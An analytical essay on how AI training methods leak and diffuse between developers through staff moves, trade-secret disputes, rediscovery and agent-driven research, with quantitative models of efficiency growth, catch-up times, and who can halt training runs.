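Even if a developer publishes nothing, keeps its weights on its own servers and closes the accounts of suspected distillers, its employees will still know how it trains its models, and some will leave for a competitor. A rival that hires none of them can see from a product launch that a new method works, and then try to find it independently.

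### What a departing researcher knows

Published code mostly contains the ideas that worked. Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried 700 edits and kept 20, and someone who reads only the resulting code learns nothing about the other 680. A researcher who has run this kind of search inside a company remembers roughly which directions failed, and can save a new employer from paying to try them again. That cost is large, since most of the compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments, according to Epoch AI. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

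Researchers also know which details matter at scale. For example, a former Moonshot engineer who saw Muon running slowly at another company might recognise that the training library's data layout was the cause.

Some of this knowledge is shared across a team. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge built up over years of working together. A researcher who moves alone leaves some of this behind, so a rival probably gains more when colleagues leave together. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. The AlphaFold 2 paper had 29 named authors, and 13 have now left DeepMind, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

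### Where researchers go

Nolan's figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 60% joined Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%). The count leaves out managers and executives, who may know the most about a company's plans.

The table shows Zeki's ratio of hires to departures alongside figures from SignalFire, an investment firm, for employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports the SignalFire figures.

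| Company | Hires per departure | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026), down from about 12 in 2023 | 78% |

Hires per departure partly measures growth, because a fast-growing company can lose many people and still have a high ratio. Retention is a better guide to how much knowledge leaves. A third of OpenAI's recruits left within two years, though not all of them joined a rival.

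SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one. SignalFire expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. Anthropic gains more know-how from these moves than it loses, but a single engineer who knows an idea can still take it from Anthropic to a competitor.

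Some of the researchers who change companies work on AI-driven research itself. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she co-founded, in the summer of 2026. According to Axios, The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

Secrecy may push researchers to leave. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some sensitive ones, so that competitors would not benefit. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with these rules, which may have made the company less attractive to people who want to publish. The timing is weak evidence, because staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. But if the explanation is even partly right, a company that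 restricts publication causes more of its ideas to leave with departing staff.

### Non-competes and trade secrets

An employer could slow these moves with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a rival for some time after leaving. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, where a rule dating from 1872 voids such agreements, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 California has also forbidden employers to enforce non-competes signed in other states.

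Other places allow non-competes. English courts, for example, can enforce one against a researcher in London if its terms are reasonable. Fortune (2025) lists strict non-competes and very high pay among the ways companies try to keep AI researchers. A non-compete only delays the transfer of know-how, but AI moves fast enough that much of it could be out of date after a year.

A Californian employer has to rely mainly on trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or a breach of confidence, and using or disclosing a secret obtained that way. It expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, and a court can't use it to keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know. Knowledge of failed experiments can count as a trade secret in principle, but to win such a case, the old employer would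 have to prove that a competitor never ran a certain experiment because of that secret.

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former xAI employees had taken source code for its chatbot Grok and other confidential information with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

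xAI then filed a new version that centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation. Asking applicants about their past work does not amount to inducing them to reveal secrets, she held, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

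Apple is also suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Unlike xAI's first complaint, this accusation concerns OpenAI's own conduct.

Prosecutors had stronger evidence against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, because he uploaded confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), the jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages about Google's TPU and GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform in one document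 that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did so because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison for the thefts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient.

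Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), with five targets in total (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions came more than three years after his last upload. They may deter other engineers, but anyone who has already read the files will still know what they contain.

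Ding's uploads left records that prosecutors could use, but a researcher who leaves with only what they remember creates no such records. The new employer also runs little risk unless someone can show that it knowingly obtained or used a secret. xAI's case against OpenAI failed on this point, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

### How much insiders know

These moves matter only if insiders know something that outsiders don't. Buck, an outsider at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the difference in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He asks how many months early he would have to learn everything he learns as an outsider for this to be as useful as a job at a frontier developer. His median guess is 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

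He gives several reasons why the figure is small. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data, so the closed companies probably have few large secrets. He concedes that distillation weakens this argument, because a follower that copies a leader's answers can be further behind in methods than in scores. Competition also makes companies release their models soon after training them. Employees learn mainly about their own company, while the most interesting secret may be at another one.

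However, developers have kept large secrets. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew that model size and dataset size should grow in equal proportion before DeepMind published the finding in 2022.

Buck's number is probably too low for a rival developer. He was asking what would help him make AI safe, and for that purpose he considers algorithms and architecture the least important inside knowledge. A competitor could use those details to train a better model. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider. Company staff sometimes tell him things that seem to be important proprietary information, and he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. These leaks presumably reach competitors too, so a company's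 rivals may already know some of what it considers secret.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for company secrets in the test results of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled a model's score *y* on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as

log [*y* / (1 − *y*)] = *a* + 0.79 log₁₀ *C* + period effect + developer effect + remainder

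where *C* is training compute. The period effect stands for progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect is whatever makes one company's models better than their compute and release date would predict. Dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result turns it into a multiple of compute. DeepSeek's effect, measured against small developers, is 0.28, which gives a factor of 10^(0.28/0.79), or about 2.3. Microsoft's is 1.41, which gives about 60.

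Some companies get more out of their compute than others, but a departing researcher could take only part of that advantage, because it comes partly from good datasets, the use of teacher models and skilled engineering. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After the formula accounts for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile among the major developers uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

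The results are less informative about the companies with the most to hide. OpenAI's coefficient corresponds to a factor of about 10, but the margin of error is so wide that the true factor could be 1, and the compute figures for its models are outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, so a rival that learned all of a leader's methods would still need the chips. Their main analysis also excludes reasoning models such as o1, the best-known secret of the period, because their data did not cover the compute that these models use while answering.

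### From o1 to R1

A rival can benefit from a discovery before it knows any details. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method would be worth $100 million to a company and that finding out how to make it work costs $20 million. A company that gives the method a 10% chance of working expects to gain $10 million, so it doesn't try. Then a competitor releases a product that depends on the method. The company now puts the chance at 90% and its expected gain at $90 million, so the search is worth paying for. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect.

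OpenAI's o1 is the best-dated example.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By November 2023 | OpenAI has Q*, the project that led to o1 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first versions, o1-preview and o1-mini |
| About two weeks later | Anthropic has reimplemented the method, according to hearsay that Epoch AI repeats |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights |

OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It kept the reasoning traces and training details hidden. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, although OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek relied partly on distillation. The company already had some of the parts, including its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO, which it had published in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took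 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

The rumours about Q* that reached the press in November 2023 had no comparable effect, and no competitor released a similar model in the ten months before o1. Perhaps the rumours had too little detail, or were too weak a reason to move researchers off other projects. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method.

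Knowing the outline of AlphaFold 2's design was enough for a small academic team to get close to its accuracy without distillation. The team did not know the training details, but it built RoseTTAFold within seven months of DeepMind announcing its results. The two papers came out on the same day, 15 July 2021, so the team could not have copied the missing details from DeepMind's paper. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. The details DeepMind had withheld may account for much of the gap.

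Rediscovery still takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. Working out what makes the method succeed adds to the delay. The owner of a secret can keep that lead but has no legal claim against a rival that finds the method independently.

### When agents do the research

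Researchers remember only some of their failed experiments, and take that knowledge with them when they leave. Agents need written records, such as the shared log that Ning and colleagues' agents kept, to pass results from one run to the next. A company that does its research this way turns much of its know-how into files. A thief who copied the log would get the failures as well as the successes, in a form that another company's agents could use immediately. But copying a file is easier to detect and to prove in court than remembering an experiment, as Ding's case showed.

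If agents let a few employees supervise work that once took a large team, the company can also keep its findings within a smaller group. Each member of that group then knows more and is worth more to a competitor. For now, the prospect of automation may be speeding up moves between developers, since some researchers told Axios they expect their bargaining power to fall as AI takes over more of their work.

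Buck expects the information gap between AI companies and outsiders to shrink at first, because competition forces early releases. He thinks the gap could widen again if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that the company feels safely ahead. The company could then delay releases and use its best models internally, and outsiders would learn less about its progress at a time when each month of progress matters more.

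A company that rents its agents may also reveal its research to the provider. Weco AI used models from Anthropic and Google to improve its research agent, so its prompts went to companies that do similar research themselves. Whether those companies can learn from the prompts depends on the contract.

Agents at two companies may also make the same discovery without any leak. Companies that give the same rented model similar code and the same goal could well find some of the same improvements, just as the four Athanor agents all chose the same dataset. If agents can easily work out a change from public material, its owner may struggle to defend it as a trade secret.

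### Can agents rebuild a known improvement?

In 2025 the answer was mostly no. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 steps in the history of the NanoGPT speedrun into tests. An agent received the code of one record and had to match the speed of the next. Its score was the fraction of the human speed-up that it recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

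If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that reached 9.2 minutes would score 0.8 / 2, or 40%.

Some agents received a description of the change people had made. The table gives average scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was generally the best of the four models at using the descriptions. The ranges cover five ways of organising the search.

| What the agent received | Speed-up recovered |
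|---|---|
| No description | under 20% |
| A description in plain text | 16–26% |
| A short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | 40–43% |
| All three descriptions | 24–46% |

A plain description of an idea, roughly what a departing researcher might give in conversation, helped these agents little, but pseudocode about doubled the score. An agent's log usually contains real code, which is more exact than pseudocode, so a leaked log would probably have helped them more than a description of the idea.

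More information did not always help. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single description than with none, apparently because its attempts at complicated changes were full of bugs. One record depended on a software module that may have been too new for the models to have seen in training. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the module, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%. Errors also accumulated when the best agent had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

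These models are now well over a year old, and newer agents do much better. Claude Fable 5 scored 82% in Prime Intellect's offline test of August 2026, using the same formula with training steps in place of minutes. It had no description of the human solution. But it was the best of 18 models, and the test covered only optimizers. Some runs also lasted more than a week, compared with at most 20 hours in the 2025 benchmark, and the model may have seen related solutions in its training data.

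Athanor came closer to the case of a company with a secret recipe. Its agents matched Alibaba's post-trained model without Alibaba's full recipe and data, so Alibaba could have prevented this only by withholding the raw model, not by guarding its recipe more closely.

Both results come from small models, on which an agent can make many attempts. An improvement that helps only at large scale is harder to rediscover, because each test takes far more compute. A follower's agents might propose the right change and discard it because it made no difference on the models they had enough compute to train.

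## What a spread improvement is worth, and to whom

A leader usually has the same improvements as its followers, and more chips to use them on. An improvement can therefore make an old capability affordable to many developers and still leave the leader as far ahead as before.

### Access and performance

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe this with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*:

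p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Cheaper chips raise fₕ, and algorithmic improvements raise fₐ. Either change lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance a given budget buys (the performance effect).

The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

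Pilz, Heim and Brown show both effects together by imagining a large AI company, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none can train a model with capability X. As methods and chips improve, the large company gets X first and has no competitors for a while. The medium-sized company gets it next, then the individual. By then the large company's models can do much more than X.

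The leader can lose its advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves performance on that task. In direct competition, however, even a tiny lead can be valuable. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, no matter how fast they all are.

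Distillation has a large access effect and a much smaller performance effect. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This worked only because the teacher already existed, so a leader that wants a capability no model has yet gains much less from distillation.

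### How long a capability stays expensive

Suppose a leader needed compute C to reach some capability, and another developer has only c. If methods become g times as efficient each year and the smaller developer can use all the improvements, its effective compute after t years is c × gᵗ. It reaches the capability when this equals C, so

t = ln(C/c) / ln(g)

For a hundredfold gap and g = 3, this gives 4.6 / 1.1 = 4.2 years, without any extra chips. If the smaller developer also replaces old chips with better ones while keeping its spending constant, the wait falls to 3.2 years. This uses an estimate cited by Pilz, Heim and Brown that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year, which raises the combined rate to 4.2-fold a year. With better chips alone, the wait would be 13 years, so better methods, its own and other people's, save the smaller developer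 about ten years.

A single improvement that makes training k times as efficient shortens the wait by ln(k)/ln(g) years. At g = 3, a 1% cut in training time, like AlphaEvolve's for Gemini, saves a follower that can use it about three days. An 11% cut, like the one Karpathy's agent achieved on a small model, saves about five weeks. A follower would need many such improvements to change its position much. A lasting rise in g would matter more, since doubling it from 3 to 6 cuts the 4.2-year wait to 2.6 years.

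### Estimates of efficiency growth

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which combines several such estimates, the study found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which most writers round to three. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same yearly range.

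Some later estimates are higher and others are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6-fold a year by combining many tests into one scale of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured only 1.57-fold in small experiments.

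| Estimate | Growth per year | Years to close a hundredfold gap with fixed compute | The same with fixed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The threefold rate covers only pre-training, and its data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models. The 6-fold, 16-fold and 60-fold rates include some gains from post-training. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

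Reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute to answer. Scher compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

The highest rates also depend heavily on a few models. For each level of a test score, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then took a weighted average of the rates for all levels. At one level, the line covered six models released over less than seven months and implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Without that level, the average falls from about 57-fold to 25-fold per year. This method can produce absurd results when two models come out close together. GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4 and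 appeared a month later, which would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold per year.

Scher himself expects about 20-fold rather than 60-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold. One critic objected that developers tailor newer models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Even so, when the two forecast how much the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall in a year, the critic said about 13-fold and Scher said 20-fold.

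Scher also distinguishes catching up from progress at the frontier. Unlike the leader, a follower already knows that a capability is possible and can train on a more advanced model's outputs. So the cost of matching last year's best model could fall 20-fold in a year even if the leader's own methods became only three times as efficient. The catch-up formula should use the higher rate, provided the follower has access to the leader's outputs.

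Patel and Han got their low figure by training small models on public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Over that period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, but the two together gave only about a 15-fold gain. The experiment left out synthetic data and improvements that help only large models, so it probably understates what a large developer gained.

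Several estimates close to threefold a year measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a halving time of about eight months for training compute, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year, and a threefold rate based on the price of using open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the price-based rate as 3.22-fold and combines it with the training estimates because they agree. But the two Alibaba models show that a model can become cheaper to train and more expensive to run.

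Ho, who led the studies behind the 3-fold and 6-fold rates, now guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He accepts the criticism that his earlier work assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, so its estimates may have been far off. At tenfold a year, a developer with fixed compute closes a hundredfold gap in two years. That would take 6.6 years at 2-fold and 1.2 years at 50-fold.

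### What made the best models better

Mertens and colleagues estimate how much improved methods contribute to new capabilities, using the same regression they used to look for company secrets. Savings in reaching old capabilities don't measure this contribution.

They estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the year to September 2023 and the nine months to March 2025, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints. The growth was not steady, because the estimate for the months in between is slightly higher than the estimate for the last period. When they include only major developers, the shared gain is about 2.2-fold, and the margin of error includes no gain.

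The table shows how much each factor contributed to two changes in scores on MMLU-Pro. One is the rise in the best score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other is the shift to smaller models that score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Each contribution is a change in ln[*y* / (1 − *y*)], where *y* is the score.

| Factor | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
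|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the top models, compute grew about 5,000-fold and accounts for more than the entire rise in scores. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarize as 80% to 90%. Among lower-scoring models, compute fell 50-fold while scores rose slightly. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to making up for the lost compute. When Mertens and colleagues also included smaller developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell nearly 8,000-fold.

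Nvidia was the most efficient developer, slightly ahead of Microsoft. It got about 61 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer.

We can also use the regression to estimate what a leaked method is worth at the frontier. A method that triples efficiency would raise a model's score from 80% to about 85%, while ten times as much compute would raise it to about 90%. A rival would want those five points, but they would not make up for a large shortage of chips.

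These results only cover the period up to March 2025. When Mertens and colleagues put back the ten reasoning models they had left out, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. Leaving out the models with the least reliable compute figures didn't change the overall pattern. The estimates also depend on the test used, since shared progress was worth 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro but 11-fold on a mathematics test.

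### Who gains most from a new method

The catch-up formula used so far is based on the assumption that an improvement multiplies every developer's compute by the same factor. That is wrong for scale-dependent improvements, and the formula overstates how much they help the smaller developer.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the study behind the threefold rate had found between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested on small models gave less than a twofold gain each. Together with estimates for changes they could not test, the total came to less than 100-fold. They could explain most of the rest only by extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023:

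- replacing the LSTM with an early form of the transformer gives 352-fold;
- balancing model size and data gives 3.7-fold;
- all the other changes give 2.6-fold.

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give in a decade. A university group working at that scale may have gained more from buying new chips than from a decade of published research on methods.

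For a small developer, g in the catch-up formula must therefore be the rate of improvement at its own scale. If methods improve threefold a year for the leader but only twofold for a developer with a hundredth of the compute, the small developer waits 6.6 years instead of 4.2. The leader also pulls further ahead. If a new method multiplies the small developer's effective compute by 4 and the leader's by 20, a hundredfold gap becomes a 500-fold gap, even though both developers have the same method.

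Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because small tests can miss such improvements or even make them look harmful. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that leading developers can also hire more top researchers and often design their own chips, so they may benefit from an improvement well before anyone else hears of it.

The evidence for scale-dependence is still thin. Ho notes that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow its gap with the transformer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test the idea because there were too few suitable models of very different sizes.

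Mertens and colleagues ran separate regressions for the larger and smaller models of major developers. Shared progress was equivalent to about a 51-fold increase in compute for the larger models and a 1.7-fold increase for the smaller ones. This is weak evidence at best that shared progress helps larger models more. Each group has only 61 models, and extra compute raised scores less in the larger group, which inflates the 51-fold figure.

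Better data may favour small developers instead. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for useless material, while large models can learn from the good parts of almost any data. They found that data contributed about three times as much as model recipes at small scale. Nobody has tested whether filtering matters less at frontier scale, but if it does, a leaked method for selecting data would be worth more to a follower than to the leader's closest rival.

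### Do low-budget developers catch up?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with a leader whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and shared methods. Whether the developer with the fixed budget ever catches up depends on how one measures capability.

They prove that the gap shrinks to zero in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. If it has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Log log C grows very slowly (squaring the compute adds only 0.69), and most unlimited measures in common use grow faster.

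Suppose the two developers start level, methods improve threefold a year for both, and the leader also increases its compute fivefold a year. That compute growth is about the recent trend for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose also that error is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.15, which is close to one published estimate for language models. The table gives each developer's error as a fraction of its starting value.

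| Years | Leader | Low-budget developer | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 125 |

The difference peaks after about four years and then shrinks, but the ratio keeps growing. Someone who asks short questions and checks the answers cares about the difference, so they would eventually see little reason to pay for the leader's model. The ratio matters to someone who wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible, because when a task has many steps that must all succeed, halving the error at each step roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish. After 20 years, the leader's agent could complete tasks 125 times as long.

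Chess programs show the same pattern. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so it is strong enough for anyone who only wants to beat people, but a larger computer can still beat it.

Scale-dependent improvements and trade secrets delay this convergence but don't prevent it, as long as some progress continues to reach everyone. The proof gives no dates, and in this example the low-budget developer loses ground for four years before it starts to gain. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that the leader can keep increasing its spending. If revenue stopped keeping up with spending, the gap in compute could shrink.

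### What a leak changes

These studies support two views of how much a leaked method matters, which are compatible because they address different questions. Mertens and colleagues consider who will have the best model, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant in AI without better access to compute. On that view, a leaked method changes little at the frontier, because a rival with too few chips stays behind. Pilz, Heim and Brown are concerned with how many people can eventually train a model with a given dangerous capability. Any improvement that spreads makes that capability cheap sooner.

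Suppose a leader has 100 times as much compute as a small developer and a secret method that triples efficiency, so its lead in effective compute is 300-fold. If other methods improve threefold a year for both, the small developer needs ln(300)/ln(3) = 5.2 years to match the leader's current model. If the secret leaks, the lead falls only to 100-fold, and the wait falls to 4.2 years. If the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, it will have about 85,000 times as much compute as the small developer at the end of those 4.2 years. The leak hardly affects who leads, but it gives the small developer the old capability a year earlier.

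How much that year matters depends on the capability. Fogelson and colleagues give examples in which most of the harm may come once a model is good enough, such as helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability or guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Better models elsewhere don't help much in these cases unless someone uses them for defence. In other cases the harm has no clear upper limit, for example when attackers compete with defenders over how many targets the attackers can reach. The leader's advantage then lasts, and it matters a great deal who leads.

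Leaders could use the extra year to prepare. A company whose model finds software flaws could help others fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where a better model might not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design. Some specialised models also need little compute from the start. Pilz, Heim and Brown estimate that training AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so few developers would ever have lacked the chips to build something similar.

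People also disagree about whether wide access makes the world less safe. If one badly behaved model is enough to cause a catastrophe, every additional developer adds to the risk. If many well-behaved models can together contain a bad one, wider access could reduce the risk. Fogelson and colleagues set out both positions without choosing between them.

These waiting times apply to a developer that has to train its own model. Anyone who can use a downloaded model waits only until a company with enough chips publishes the weights of one, which has recently taken months. Keeping a training method secret therefore delays access to a dangerous capability only while every developer that has the capability keeps its weights closed.

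## Who can halt what

Many people, each controlling something different, would have to act to keep a method or a model closed. A chief executive can end a training run within minutes, but once a competitor's researchers have read a paper, nobody can take back what they learned from it.

### Inside a company

A developer's managers have the most direct control, because they can stop a training run, cancel a release, close a customer's account and decide which findings to publish. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

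Managers can also refuse to use an idea. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, to check that they are safe and that staff can still monitor the resulting model. If a research agent finds a change that makes training cheaper but the model's reasoning harder to follow, Anthropic can leave it out, but a competitor that finds the same change can still use it.

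A board with formal authority cannot always enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A board that ordered a long halt could face the same threat, although the OpenAI dispute was not about halting a training run. Departing staff would take their know-how with them.

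### Hosts and suppliers

Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can remove a file from their own servers, but anyone who has cloned a repository normally has its complete history. Removing nanochat from GitHub would therefore inconvenience new users without affecting existing ones.

Meta's experience in 2023 shows how little a takedown can achieve. The company gave the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights as a torrent, which lets users copy a file directly from each other's computers. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies and links, but the weights kept circulating.

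A cloud provider can stop a customer's training run by cutting off access to its chips. This works best against developers that lack their own data centres and can't find another provider. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, the site went offline for about a month and returned with another host. A frontier run would take longer to move because it needs far more specialised hardware than a social network. Developers can more easily find alternatives for selling access to a finished model. Anthropic offers its latest Claude model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

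Chip suppliers can limit future training runs by refusing new orders, but they have much less power over chips they have already delivered. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so a developer that owns enough of them can keep training.

### Governments

No US federal agency licenses training runs. A president might try to stop one under an emergency statute such as the Defense Production Act, but none has done so, and nobody knows whether the courts would allow it. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would let regulators block both releases and internal training.

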